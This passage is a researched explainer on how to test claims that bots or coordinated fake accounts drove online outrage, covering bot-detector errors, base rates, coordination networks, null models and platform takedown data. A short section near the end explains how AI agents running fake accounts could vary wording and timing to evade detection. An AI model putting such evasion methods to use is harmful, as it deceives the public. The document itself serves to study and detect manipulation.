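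Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that the best guess for the number of social bots following the German parties was zero, which goes further than their evidence. Finding none in a sample of 109 is statistically compatible with a true share of nearly 3%, or more than 7,000 of the flagged accounts. They didn't check the accounts that Botometer had rated human, although their tests showed that it missed many bots. Eleven accounts in the vaccine sample had vanished before they could inspect them, and fake accounts may be more likely to vanish than real ones. A carefully run false persona might also pass this kind of inspection.

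Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) published the fullest reply to Gallwitz and Kreil, *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. Two of them, Yang and Filippo Menczer, helped develop Botometer. The group objects that public figures often have media teams and don't represent ordinary users, and that testing one detector can't discredit a whole field. They also accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of changing the definition of a bot. Many detectors count any partly automated account as a bot, while Gallwitz and Kreil classed automatic news feeds as human.

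The complaint about public figures is fair, but it doesn't apply to the flagged accounts from the two published studies. The argument over definitions matters less than it first appears, because even if every automated account in the vaccine sample counted as a bot, Botometer would be right about five accounts out of 121. Cresci and colleagues have a stronger case when they object that the conclusion is too broad. These tests discredit particular uses of Botometer, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledged that a newer version performed better overall.

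The two sides give similar practical advice. Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem" and tell researchers to check a sample of the results by hand. The developers' guide, *Botometer 101* (2022), shows that moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 changes a study's result, and advises users to test cut-offs on their own data. Using several detectors doesn't remove the need for these checks. *Unmasking Social Bots* (Giroux, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2025) notes that detectors often disagree about the same account without indicating how uncertain their results are.

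### Counts that made the news

In May 2020, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University announced that nearly half of the accounts tweeting about COVID-19 were probably bots. They used a different detector, so Botometer's failures don't refute their figure. But it is also a count of flagged accounts, so it needs the same kind of check.

Gallwitz and Kreil describe two pandemic studies that checked accounts by hand. A team studying opposition to masks inspected 500 random accounts and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29. Another team, studying views on vaccines, found that only one of the 68 accounts Botometer had flagged in a sample of 675 was automated. That is a false positive rate of about 10%, the same as in the supermarket example. A 10% error rate couldn't by itself explain the Carnegie Mellon figure of nearly half, but much larger errors do occur, as the list of German party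 followers shows. Without a hand-checked sample of the same COVID-19 tweets, we can't tell whether the figure reflects a huge number of bots or mistakes by the classifier.

When Twitter sued Elon Musk in 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, Musk cited Botometer results to argue that Twitter had more bots than it admitted. Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour* describes how the tool's creator publicly disputed that use. Yang and Menczer (2022) argued that even a precise count of inauthentic accounts would do little to solve the problems people blame on them. They had found in their own research that verified, high-profile accounts openly spread misinformation about COVID-19.

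Low bot counts need checking too. In September 2020 many Australians suspected that bots were behind #DanLiedPeopleDied, a hashtag attacking Daniel Andrews, the premier of Victoria, over the pandemic. Timothy Graham, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, ran a bot detector on more than 2,000 accounts that used it. According to Gizmodo Australia (2020), only two had a 50% chance of being a bot. Graham also found just nine bots on one hashtag attacking the prime minister, Scott Morrison, and two on another, so the result didn't favor one political side.

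Even if such a detector caught only one bot in five, as Botometer did at the strict cut-off, two flagged accounts would suggest about ten bots among 2,000 users, which is far too few to explain the hashtag. This conclusion would fail only if the bots were of a kind the detector could barely detect. A low bot count also doesn't rule out trolls. Graham considered trolling the larger concern and pointed to recently created anonymous accounts piling onto divisive subjects.

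### Commercial reports on backlashes

Companies now sell this kind of analysis to brands and supply it to the press. In August 2025 the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel changed its logo, and analytics firms attributed part of the angry reaction to bots. Similar reports followed in 2026 about the music service Spotify and the singer Chappell Roan.

When Spotify temporarily replaced its app icon with a disco ball, Cyabra, which sells fake-account detection, classed 23% of the profiles discussing the change as inauthentic. The Miami Herald's *Spotify logo backlash was amplified by bad actors* reports that figure without an error rate or an explanation of how Cyabra reached it. It also cites research that puts the usual share of bots in online discussion of events at around 20%, a figure that presumably also counts flagged accounts. If we take both numbers at face value, the Spotify discussion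 had roughly the usual share of bots.

The story gives enough figures for a rough removal test. Just over 70% of the content from the suspect profiles was negative, against nearly 66% from the others. If the suspect profiles wrote 23% of the content, removing them would lower the negative share by about one percentage point. Even if they wrote far more, the share couldn't fall by much more than four points. Cyabra called the backlash real but said inauthentic accounts had made it "measurably worse". It also said their posts had 13.6 million potential views, a measure of how many people might have seen them.

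The Chappell Roan case began when the footballer Jorginho alleged that a security guard linked to the singer had reduced his daughter to tears. Roan replied that the guard wasn't on her team. The research firm GUDEA analyzed 100,030 posts by 54,334 users from March 20 to 22, 2026. IBTimes UK's *Is Chappell Roan Victim To 'Bot-Driven Online Attack'?* (2026) reports GUDEA's finding that 4.2% of the users were "non-typical" and produced more than 23% of the content, but the article's subheading calls these accounts bots.

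The posting rates are a reason for more caution. About 2,280 accounts wrote some 23,000 posts, or roughly ten each over three days, while the other users averaged about one and a half. A devoted fan, a gossip columnist or an angry football supporter could easily write ten posts in three days. If GUDEA used frequent posting as one sign of a non-typical account, we should expect these accounts to have posted a lot. The article also doesn't report how many of their posts attacked Roan and how many defended her. Without those counts, we can't tell whether the accounts turned sentiment against her.

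A claim that bots promoted a hashtag is almost impossible to check if the data aren't released. In 2022 the British firm Logically reported that a botnet, a group of bots under common control, had promoted #KeepPrisonsSingleSex, a hashtag about which prisons should hold transgender women. *I am extremely sceptical of claims that "Gender Critical" tweeters are bots* reports that Logically declined to share its data with the journalist O'Malley, who collected the tweets independently when the hashtag trended again a few days later. The day it trended, users posted only 3,351 original tweets and 8,483 retweets, which a committed group of real supporters could produce. One user had retweeted the hashtag 258 times in a week.

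Logically had treated usernames made of a name and a number as a frequent sign of bots. O'Malley found more than 800 accounts with numbers in their names, and those examined more closely seemed to belong to real people who also posted about other things. This shows that the hashtag could trend without a botnet, but it doesn't disprove the original report, because the second burst was partly a reaction to that report and the botnet might have been active only in January.

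Companies that analyze social media can have a financial interest in what they report about bots. A vendor that finds bots gives brands a reason to buy monitoring. The finding also gives the brand or celebrity a reason to discount the criticism, and the real people who complained are taken less seriously. Graphika argues that bots are rarely enough to drive a conversation and that companies waste money chasing false positives, but it has the opposite incentive, because it sells the broader analysis it recommends instead. Its comparison with K-pop fans is still useful, since real fans post at volumes that many detectors would flag as suspicious.

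A firm's interest in the result is a good reason to ask for evidence, though its report may still be right. Gallwitz and Kreil would ignore any claim about bots that comes without a list of account IDs. Their rule is strict, and a firm may have legitimate reasons not to accuse named accounts in public. But it could still give the list to independent researchers and publish its definition of "inauthentic" and the error rate from a hand-checked sample.

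### What fake engagement costs

None of this means that fake accounts are rare. Since 2019 NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, has tested platforms by buying fake activity for its own posts. Because the researchers place the orders, they know the activity is fake without relying on a bot score.

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports a 2025 round of tests in which the researchers published 126 non-political posts on seven platforms and ordered engagement from commercial sellers. The posts received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares from 30,011 different accounts. On X, €10 could buy 156,000 views. In a separate test with advertisements, €121 bought another 17,442 comments. Instagram's ads received more than three times as many fake comments as ordered, while TikTok's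 received none.

The platforms are getting better at removing such accounts. After five weeks they had removed an average of 50.4%, compared with 13% in 2024, though the rate ranged from 96% on the Russian network VKontakte to 4% on TikTok. On VKontakte, engagement from the deleted accounts stayed in place. Reporting fake accounts had limited effect, and no platform removed more than a quarter of those the researchers reported.

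The team also found that most of the other material these accounts promoted was non-political, including cryptocurrency scams and advertising. The political activity supported different sides. Accounts on X boosted posts against the Biden administration, some on Bluesky followed critics of Donald Trump, and others promoted Indian politicians or China's military strength. The same pool of accounts can serve many customers, so finding some of them in a dispute reveals little about who is behind it.

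The experiment measures how easy fake engagement is to buy, not how much of it was present in any particular dispute. But such low prices make it more plausible that, as assumed earlier, most large disputes contain some fake activity, even when nobody manufactured the dispute itself.

### What people see in a suspicious profile

If classifiers need human checks, it matters how accurately people can identify bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser believe that experienced researchers can do so by combining software with close manual examination, but they note that crowdsourced volunteers and workers have failed to identify the more complex bots. Looking at one profile at a time may be the problem. Some bots in a network that used ChatGPT could individually pass for ordinary users and were revealed only by their similarity to one another, which has to be detected at the group level.

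Gallwitz and Kreil cite a 2021 study by Wischnewski and colleagues as evidence that people also treat opposing political views as a sign that an account is a bot. This fits the earlier finding that bot accusations on Twitter had almost no relation to Botometer scores after 2017. Graham warned that people were using the word "bot" to discredit opponents.

The bias can enter the software through its training data. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that laypeople labeled many of the accounts in Botometer's training data using weak clues, such as a missing profile picture or political disagreement. Some accounts were labeled bots because they appeared to take part in "follow trains", in which political activists follow one another to gain followers quickly. A classifier trained on such labels may repeat the labelers' prejudices as a precise-looking number. Using independent labelers who follow the same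 written rules, as Cresci and colleagues recommend, would reduce this risk. For a political dispute, it would also help to recruit labelers from both sides and hide the content of the posts from them where possible.

### Accounts written by language models

Clumsy or repetitive text used to suggest automation, but a language model can now write in a different style for each account and reply sensibly to strangers. The NATO researchers also built a program that registered accounts automatically on four platforms. TikTok and YouTube didn't require it to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle meant to stop software from signing up.

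One response is to judge an account more by how it behaves than by what it writes. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) convert an account's history into a string of symbols. A reply, a pause, an original post, another pause and a repost become "p.T.r". A second string records whether each post contains text, links, images and so on. They then cut the strings into segments and measure how much each differs from what came before. Genuine users tended to change moderately over time. Some bots hardly changed, while others changed abruptly, perhaps because their owners had given them a new purpose.

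The researchers tested the method on 1,140 accounts from the ChatGPT network, which had spread cryptocurrency scams, and an equal number of human accounts. It scored 0.94 for both precision (the share of flagged accounts that were bots) and recall (the share of bots that it flagged). On a larger collection of older Twitter bots, it scored 0.86 on both measures, while the fourth version of Botometer scored 0.93 for precision and 0.91 for recall.

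Those results come from test sets with a far higher share of bots than most discussions have. Suppose the program misses 6% of bots and wrongly flags 6% of humans, which would roughly match its score on the ChatGPT network. Among the supermarket's 10,000 critics, it would flag 470 of the 500 bots and 570 real people, so fewer than half of its flags would be correct.

The comparison may also have been too easy. The human accounts came from collections assembled between 2017 and 2019, years before ChatGPT existed, so the program could have learned some differences between older and newer Twitter activity as well as between people and bots. Cresci and colleagues warn about this kind of shortcut, in which a detector picks up on how the accounts were collected. Operators also have much better language models today than that network had.

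Even a perfect detector of machine-written text wouldn't show whether an account is fake, because a customer with a genuine complaint may ask a chatbot to write it.

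## Judging groups: when similar behavior shows coordination

Fake accounts that look convincing individually may still behave too much alike. If 50 of the supermarket's critics keep posting the same links within seconds of one another, their lifelike profiles are weak evidence that they are genuine. Researchers therefore look for coordination across groups as well as scoring individual accounts. But real people also behave alike, especially when they have just read the same news.

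### From shared actions to clusters

Most studies that map coordination as a network follow the same four steps, according to the survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*. The investigator first chooses a set of accounts, such as everyone who criticized the chain that week, and records which links each account posted, which hashtags it used, whose posts it shared, and when.

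Next, the investigator connects any two accounts that did the same thing to the same item, such as sharing the same post. Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior*, call such a match a co-action, and the resulting map a coordination network. The map can connect accounts that don't follow each other, which is useful because a covert operator has good reason to avoid visible links between accounts.

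Sharing an obscure link is stronger evidence of a connection between accounts than sharing a popular one. Suppose 2,000 accounts discuss the supermarket, 1,500 of them link to the official recall notice, and four link to an obscure blog post. A common formula weights each item by the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared it. The recall notice gets ln(2,000/1,500), or 0.29, and the blog post gets ln(2,000/4), or 6.2, so sharing the blog post counts about 22 times as much.

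The third step is to discard weak connections, usually by setting a time window, a minimum similarity or both. The survey lists windows from one second to 11 days and reports that researchers typically choose similarity thresholds arbitrarily. A short window catches tightly synchronized accounts but misses an operator who staggers the posts, while a long one includes many more ordinary users. The placement of windows also matters, because if the investigator divides the day into separate ten-second blocks, two posts one second apart can fall into different blocks and go uncounted.

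Finally, a clustering program searches for groups of accounts with more connections to one another than to other accounts. The investigator then has to find out who these accounts are, because the network is built only from their behavior.

### How many coincidences to expect

Suppose 2,000 accounts each post the same link once, at a random moment within the same hour. They form 1,999,000 pairs. The probability that any given pair posts within ten seconds of each other is

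1 − (1 − 10/3,600)² = 0.00555

so we should expect about 11,090 such pairs without any coordination. An investigator could draw an impressive network from them, and it would mean nothing.

Repeated coincidences are more informative. If the accounts post three separate links in this way, the probability that a given pair coincides on all three is 0.00555 cubed, and the expected number of such pairs falls to about 0.34. Chance could easily produce one such pair but would be a very unlikely explanation for twenty.

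But this calculation assumes that the accounts choose their times independently, and people reacting to the same news don't. Suppose the supermarket issues three recall updates, and each time phone alerts lead all 2,000 people to post within five minutes instead of over an hour. About 131,000 pairs would then coincide on any one update, and about 563 on all three. That is more than 1,600 times as many triple matches as the first calculation predicted, even though nobody coordinated.

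The problem gets worse if the same people always react first. If 100 keen consumer activists always share each update within 30 seconds, and their timing within that window is random, about 849 of their 4,950 pairs will match on all three updates. The average activist will be connected to about 17 others, and the clustering program will find a dense group of people who may never have spoken to one another.

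### Four versions of chance

An investigator therefore needs a null model, a statistical description of how accounts would behave if they were not coordinating. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) compared four null models on 26 operations whose accounts had already been labeled. The data also included ordinary accounts discussing the same subjects, as controls.

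For each pair of accounts that acted on the same item, the researchers measured how quickly one followed the other. They then redrew the times at random 100 times and counted how often the gap was at least as short. If this happened four times, the p-value would be (4 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 5%. This is the estimated probability of a gap that short under the null model. The researchers combined these values across all the items each pair shared. Their method doesn't need a fixed time window, but the result depends heavily on how they redraw the times.

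1. The simplest model spreads actions evenly over the whole period covered by the data.
2. A second model spreads them over each account's own active period.
3. The account-activity model keeps the date of each action and draws the hour from that account's usual habits. Two people who both post at lunchtime don't look coordinated just for that reason.
4. The item-virality model draws from the times at which anyone in the data acted on that item. If everybody rushed to share the recall notice at noon, sharing it at noon is unremarkable.

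The first three models would count much of a rush to share a recall notice as suspicious. The fourth would not, but it could also miss a real campaign. If hired accounts produced most of the rush, their behavior would become the standard for normal sharing. The fourth model also cannot detect coordination when only two accounts share an item, once each. The redrawn times can never be further apart than the real ones, so the p-value is always 1. Many links and posts in the data had exactly two sharers, partly because the data included only a sample of the control accounts.

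None of the four models allows for daily habits and breaking news together. Iannucci and colleagues found that the models that treated more of the timing as chance described the control accounts better, but also treated more of the real coordination as chance.

### How large and how synchronized a group must be

Some operations are too small or too loosely synchronized for anyone to detect reliably in this kind of data. To find out which, Iannucci and colleagues gave each pair of accounts a score:

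score = −ln(p-value) − 1

The average score is 0 for pairs that match only by chance, and it rises as the matches become less likely. The operation's signal is the average score among its own pairs. The researchers divided operations into three regimes. In the "easy" regime, at least one of two fast tests can detect that a coordinated group is present. In the "hard" regime, both tests fail, although a much slower search might succeed. In the "impossible" regime, no test is reliable, however much computing power it uses.

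The boundaries depend on the total number of accounts, n, and the number in the group, k. One fast test adds up all the scores, while the other uses a matrix calculation to look for a block of accounts with raised scores. The signal has to exceed the smaller of their two limits:

√(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1)) and √n / (k − 1)

The "impossible" regime lies below the smaller of these two values:

√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)) and √2 × n/k²

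For 10,000 accounts, the formulas give these results:

| Size of group | Pairs in the group | Impossible below | Easy above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.47 | 2.04 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

A group of 500 is easier to detect than a group of 50 because it has about 100 times as many pairs, so small departures from chance add up even if no single pair looks suspicious. Unconnected pairs have a typical p-value (a geometric mean) of about 0.37. For the fast tests to work, that value has to fall to about 0.05 in a group of 50, but only to about 0.35 in a group of 500.

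If the group of 50 had a signal of 1, an exhaustive search could in theory detect it, but it would have to examine about 3 × 10¹³⁵ possible groups, which is why Iannucci and colleagues call this regime hard. For signals between 0.47 and about 0.66, nobody has proved whether any test works.

"Impossible" here means that, for every test, the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of missing a real group is at least 0.34. This sum is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a perfect test, so a test could still do better than guessing. The formulas are approximations, and they assume that scores for different pairs are independent and that the whole group is equally coordinated.

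Identifying a group's members is at least as difficult as detecting that the group exists. The figure of 0.057 also depends on a null model that is almost exactly right. Under the account-activity model, the average score among control accounts was typically 0.005 instead of 0. With nearly 50 million pairs among 10,000 accounts, that error would add about 250,000 to the total score, while a group of 500 at the detection limit would add only about 7,100. People reacting to news could therefore easily hide a large but loosely synchronized campaign, or be mistaken for one.

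### Finding a cluster is not finding the operation

Iannucci and colleagues applied this theory to 199 networks from the 26 operations. The networks covered seven kinds of action, such as sharing a link or replying to a post, and combinations of them. One of their search methods repeatedly removed the account that was lowering the average score until it reached the densest remaining group. They then checked whether that group was denser than expected by chance, and whether it contained more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would.

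| Null model | Networks in the easy regime | Unusually dense group found | Group matched the operation better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over the whole period | 84% | 91% | 64% |
| Even over each account's active period | 81% | 96% | 72% |
| Account activity | 54% | 95% | 56% |
| Item virality | 36% | 92% | 42% |

The search found an unusually dense group in more than nine networks out of ten, but that group often had little to do with the operation. A different search method, applied to all seven kinds of action combined, returned groups that were typically 78% to 96% control accounts. These groups were also more tightly synchronized than the real operations. Finding a dense group therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change anyone's estimate of the probability that there was a campaign.

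The methods have some value in the easy regime, where the researchers' best general method had a median F1 of 0.39 to 0.48 out of 1, depending on the null model. In the other two regimes it never exceeded 0.04. Its best result for a single kind of action was 0.62, for accounts sharing the same posts, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. But the researchers gave their method the number of the operation's accounts to look for, which a real investigator wouldn't know.

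The two crudest null models identified the operations best. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that the data made the task too easy. The dataset included at most 100 posts from each control account, all from dates when an operation was using particular hashtags, so the controls' recorded activity often covered a shorter period. The same coincidence would look much more extreme for an operation's account than for an ordinary one. The labeled data might also overrepresent careless operations, since platforms may never have caught the careful ones. Account lists from independent sources, such as a court case in South Korea, are rare.

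### What control accounts can change

Control accounts let an investigator check whether the suspect accounts behave differently from other people discussing the same subject, and this comparison can overturn a result. Wang and colleagues studied government-linked accounts and reported signs of "intentional, strategic interaction" among thirteen states. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) reexamined the idea with controls from the same periods and topics.

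They also adjusted for how active each user was and how much each campaign posted. Someone whose 20 reposts include 10 from a small foreign campaign is more suspicious than someone whose 2,000 reposts include 10 from a huge one. For each user, they multiplied two fractions: the share of the user's reposts or replies that involved the other state's accounts, and the number of those reposts or replies divided by the number of posts those accounts had written. If the small campaign wrote 100 posts, the first user scores 10/20 × 10/100, or 0.05. If the huge one wrote 10,000, the second user scores 10/2,000 × 10/10,000, or 0.000005.

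The researchers ran 197 tests, covering reposts, replies, shared links, hashtags, similar wording and very fast reposting. They found no significant coordination between any two states. For instance, accounts linked to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had appeared connected to those linked to Qatar. In the comparison with the controls, however, the p-values were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies, so chance would produce differences at least that large nearly half the time.

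Pantè and colleagues removed the statistical evidence for cooperation, but some states may still have cooperated. Some of the groups were small, with 29 accounts for Qatar and only 11 for Bangladesh, and tests on such small groups can easily miss a real connection. The results also depend on the controls, who were people who had used relevant hashtags. The researchers acknowledge that this may have selected conversations that were too broad or too narrow. In the supermarket example, the best controls would be people complaining about another chain's recall, because even an ordinary group of angry parents would look coordinated when compared with random users.

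### Campaigns the detector has not seen

Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tested how well coordination networks help detect new campaigns. They used more than 160 million tweets from ten state-backed campaigns and four legitimate communities: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, security researchers and a random set of users. Their classifier reached an F1 score of 0.98 on later activity by campaigns it was trained on, but at most 0.71 on unfamiliar campaigns and communities.

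In that more realistic test, the classifier flagged about 88% of campaign activity, but only about 60% of its flags were correct. A quarter of the test cases came from campaigns, which implies that it also flagged roughly 19% of the legitimate activity. It was therefore about 4.5 times as likely to flag campaign activity as legitimate activity (a likelihood ratio of about 4.5). If only one group in a hundred were a campaign, about 4% of the classifier's flags would be correct.

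Some of the false alarms came from politicians reacting to events. On February 5, 2019, members of Congress posted a burst of similar responses to the State of the Union address, and the classifier labeled it a disinformation campaign. It made the same mistake when Congress reacted to a declaration of national emergency and when British politicians marked Remembrance Sunday. But these events account for only three of the ten days it most often misclassified. The other seven had relatively little coordinated activity, and Vargas and colleagues couldn't link them to any event.

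The campaigns also differed from one another. One Saudi operation relied on identical tweets for most of 2018, then switched mainly to shared links and hashtags. A classifier trained on one campaign may therefore miss others, or miss the same campaign a few months later.

### When the coordinated accounts are campaigners

Even a correct finding of coordination does not show whether anyone was deceiving the public. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, analyzed 4.5 million tweets from the start of the war in 2023. They compared accounts by the people they reposted and the hashtags, links, vocabulary and images they used, then kept only the most similar 0.001% of pairs. This left 541 accounts in 11 groups of at least six. Eight groups repeatedly reposted the same people, and the other three copied and pasted the same text.

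Most of the groups engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian organizing. One promoted messages from the Ahmadiyya Muslim community, another shared Islamic greetings from a Pakistani organization, and a third asked for satellite internet access in Gaza. The researchers considered four groups more suggestive of inauthentic activity, but said that confirming this would require more evidence about the accounts. One of these four, which amplified Iran's supreme leader, was the largest group overall, with at least 143 of the 541 accounts. Advocacy therefore made up a larger share of the groups than of the accounts.

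A group that called for a ceasefire shows how hard these cases can be to judge. Its members all posted a message from a campaign by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organization that promoted the campaign openly. Apart from one tweet in Chinese, they posted nothing else of their own, but they reposted other people's tweets heavily. Elmas and colleagues thought that somebody might have used a network of bots. If so, the supporters were fake even though the cause and the sponsor were genuine, and the public evidence doesn't establish who arranged the fake support.

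The researchers also checked 191 posts that at least five members of a group had reposted. An AI model, GPT 5.2, flagged 12 as misleading, and a researcher confirmed them. The researcher didn't verify the other posts, so the check may have missed some misleading ones. All 12 were in three groups. One of these groups promoted an Indian fact-checking organization and spread a false claim that Al Jazeera had staged footage of dead bodies. The most hostile group by one measure spread none of the 12. An investigator therefore has to check what the posts claim, rather than infer from coordination or angry language that they are misleading.

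The warning from Iannucci and colleagues also applies to this study, because some pairs will always be in the most similar hundred-thousandth, whether or not anyone is coordinating. The copied messages and the concentration on a few accounts make coincidence an unlikely explanation for many of these groups, but the threshold alone could not have ruled it out.

### Patterns that ordinary users rarely produce

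Better evidence comes from behavior that has few innocent explanations. Thousands of customers might use the same hashtag within a minute of a recall, but they would be unlikely to all delete their posts right afterwards. Elmas and colleagues cite earlier research on fake Twitter trends and related tactics, in which accounts use posts and likes to manipulate the ranking algorithm, then delete them to hide the traces. Mass deletion should therefore be much more likely in a campaign than in a reaction to news. Investigators have to collect the data at the time, because a later download will not include the deleted posts.

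Combinations of actions can also suggest coordination. Two strangers may well use the same hashtag, but they are less likely to use the same five in the same order, or to combine the same link with a mention of the same person. Requiring such a combination reduces false alarms but misses looser campaigns. Similarly, Mannocci and colleagues note that requiring accounts to coordinate through every kind of action at once may leave only a few very tightly coordinated ones.

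Adding the evidence together is less strict. Iannucci and colleagues calculated that, in theory, combining M independent kinds of action divides the detection limits by √M, so four kinds would halve them. The real gain was much smaller. Pairs of connected accounts had an average of only 1.34 of the seven kinds of action in common, and different parts of an operation often did different jobs. Combining kinds of action did not make any operation easy to detect unless it was already easy to detect from a single kind.

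### Groups of AI agents

An operator can now run each account with an AI agent, a language model that chooses and carries out its own actions. If every agent words its messages differently, a search for copied text will find nothing. Comparing posts by meaning may still link some of the accounts, but it will also link real customers, who tend to make the same complaint about the same baby food.

Varied wording does less to disguise what the accounts do. A campaign that wants a hashtag to trend needs many accounts to use it, and one that wants to promote an article needs them to share it. The survey calls such actions "typically visible and non-falsifiable", which is why most detection methods rely on them. Agents could still vary the details by linking to different reports of the same story or waiting before they post. If 50 agents each shared a link at a random moment over 24 hours, we should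 expect only about 0.28 pairs of shares within ten seconds of each other, the same as for 50 strangers doing so. The operator would lose the sudden burst of activity but avoid most tests based on timing.

Research on this is at an early stage. The survey mentions simulations in which language models play both ordinary users and coordinated actors, with coordination ranging from implicit alignment to explicit collaboration. These could help researchers test their methods against agents whose instructions they know, but the simulations are still limited in scale, and the survey describes the effect on real campaigns as unknown. Elmas and colleagues found mostly simple tactics in the 2023 data. This is only weak evidence that sophisticated tactics were rare, because their method was best suited to finding accounts that behaved almost identically.

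AI can also make unconnected people look coordinated. If hundreds of customers ask the same chatbot to help them complain about a recall, their posts may share phrases and arguments that the chatbot supplied. Similar wording would then be weaker evidence of a campaign than it used to be, and people running real campaigns can now vary their wording more easily.

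## Platforms' own records and the claims checked against them

Anyone who collects enough posts can study their timing, links and wording, but the company that runs the platform also has private records. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* lists IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections), login patterns, device information and connections among accounts. DiResta spent years analyzing covert networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research center whose researchers couldn't see these records themselves.

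Suppose 50 of the supermarket's critics claim to live in 50 different towns. If the platform finds that all 50 accounts log in from the same two phones, a few people almost certainly run them, however varied the posts are. A shared IP address is weaker evidence, because many unrelated people in an office, at a university or on a mobile network may share one.

Neither finding shows who gave the orders. Phones that connect from an office in Leeds might belong to a rival chain, a marketing agency with a client it won't name, or a former supplier with a grudge. The operator may not even be in Leeds, since a virtual private network (VPN) makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else.

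In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers data on six networks of inauthentic accounts that had commented on the US midterm elections. *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022) reports that all six appeared to be in the United States, judging by the locations their users gave and some of Twitter's technical indicators. Other indicators suggested China for three networks and Iran for the other three, one of which also had indicators for Israel. The researchers warned that a sophisticated operator can manipulate such signals, and that a location is not firm evidence of a state's involvement. Twitter told them it was not attributing the activity to any government, according to a news story carried by Prasashan.

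### What takedown datasets leave out

When a platform removes a network, it sometimes gives researchers the accounts' posts. Researchers train and test many detection methods on these takedown datasets. They are the usual source of ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which accounts belonged to an operation, but they contain only posts from accounts the company caught and chose to release.

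The networks a company catches depend partly on who tips it off. Twitter began investigating one of the six midterm networks after a tip from another company. Government partners flagged a second, and the security firm Mandiant had already written about a third.

The company may also hold back some of the material. In 2022 Twitter and Meta removed accounts that had promoted pro-Western messages in the Middle East and Central Asia, and gave outside analysts "portions of the activity". Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* concluded that the data covered several covert campaigns over almost five years. Analyzing the release as one operation would therefore mix the behavior of several. Earlier, Facebook blocked a set of French-language accounts before outside analysts could look at them, so DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* relied on cached pages and other people's shares.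 It describes the result as a snapshot of the accounts' behavior.

When someone checks a suspicious surge against a list of known fake accounts, a match is good evidence that inauthentic accounts took part. Because these lists are incomplete, counting matches gives only the minimum number of inauthentic accounts involved, and finding none doesn't show that the accounts are genuine.

### The Internet Research Agency

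The accusation against the Internet Research Agency, a St. Petersburg company that employed people to run false identities on social media, held up under this kind of check. In October 2018 Twitter released an archive of tweets from 3,841 accounts that it had tied to the agency. US prosecutors had charged the company earlier that year. *Disinformation and 'fake news'*, a 2019 report by the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, cites Twitter's release along with Cardiff University research on agency accounts that tried to inflame tensions after terrorist attacks in Britain.

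In *The Public Accountability of Social Platforms*, Bastos and Mercea (2018) describe agency operatives who, besides posting, promoted rallies across the United States and contacted campaign workers. Bastos and Mercea also stress that the agency relied mainly on accounts run by people rather than software.

Inauthentic accounts took part, and investigators identified who ran them. These findings settle the second and third of the five claims, but not whether the posts changed how anyone voted. Publishing the archive also let other people check later accusations against its list.

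### Hamilton 68

Hamilton 68, a public dashboard, was a much-quoted source of such accusations. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, launched it in August 2017. It displayed the hashtags and links most popular among more than 600 Twitter accounts that the Alliance linked, "wittingly or unwittingly", to Russian influence activities. The Alliance kept the list secret. Reporters and politicians often treated a hashtag's rise on the dashboard as proof that Russian bots were promoting it.

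Twitter could see which accounts were on the list, as The Daily Dot explains, and its staff reviewed them. The journalist Matt Taibbi made the review public in January 2023, when he published internal emails as part of a series called the Twitter Files. According to a repost of his thread by The Twitter Files, the staff concluded that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". *Twitter Files and Fake Russian Collusion* quotes Yoel Roth, who later headed the company's trust and safety team, as writing that the dashboard "falsely accuses a bunch of legitimate right-leaning accounts of being Russian bots".

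The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Fact Sheet* replies that the team never claimed every account was Russian or automated. The team had looked for networks that engaged with material from Russian state media and known influence operations, then used an algorithm to pick the most influential accounts in them. It did not check each account by hand. The Alliance had warned users at the time that some of the accounts belonged to real people and many were not in Russia. It also says that the dashboard's leading subjects almost every day were Ukraine, Russia and Syria, which doesn't fit the charge that it simply relabeled conservative conversation.

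The Alliance is right that many people who quoted the dashboard ignored its instructions. But its defense also undermines how they used the dashboard. If the list included real American conservatives, a hashtag that excited conservatives would rise on the dashboard even without Russian help. The dashboard didn't measure how popular the hashtag was elsewhere on Twitter, so users had no control accounts. A rise was therefore not much more likely when Russia was promoting an American political hashtag than when it wasn't (a likelihood ratio not far above 1).

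It is harder to establish how many of the accounts were Russian, automated or neither. The quoted emails include Twitter's conclusion but not the account-by-account findings behind it, and the Alliance will not discuss who was on the list, citing the users' privacy.

### #ReleaseTheMemo

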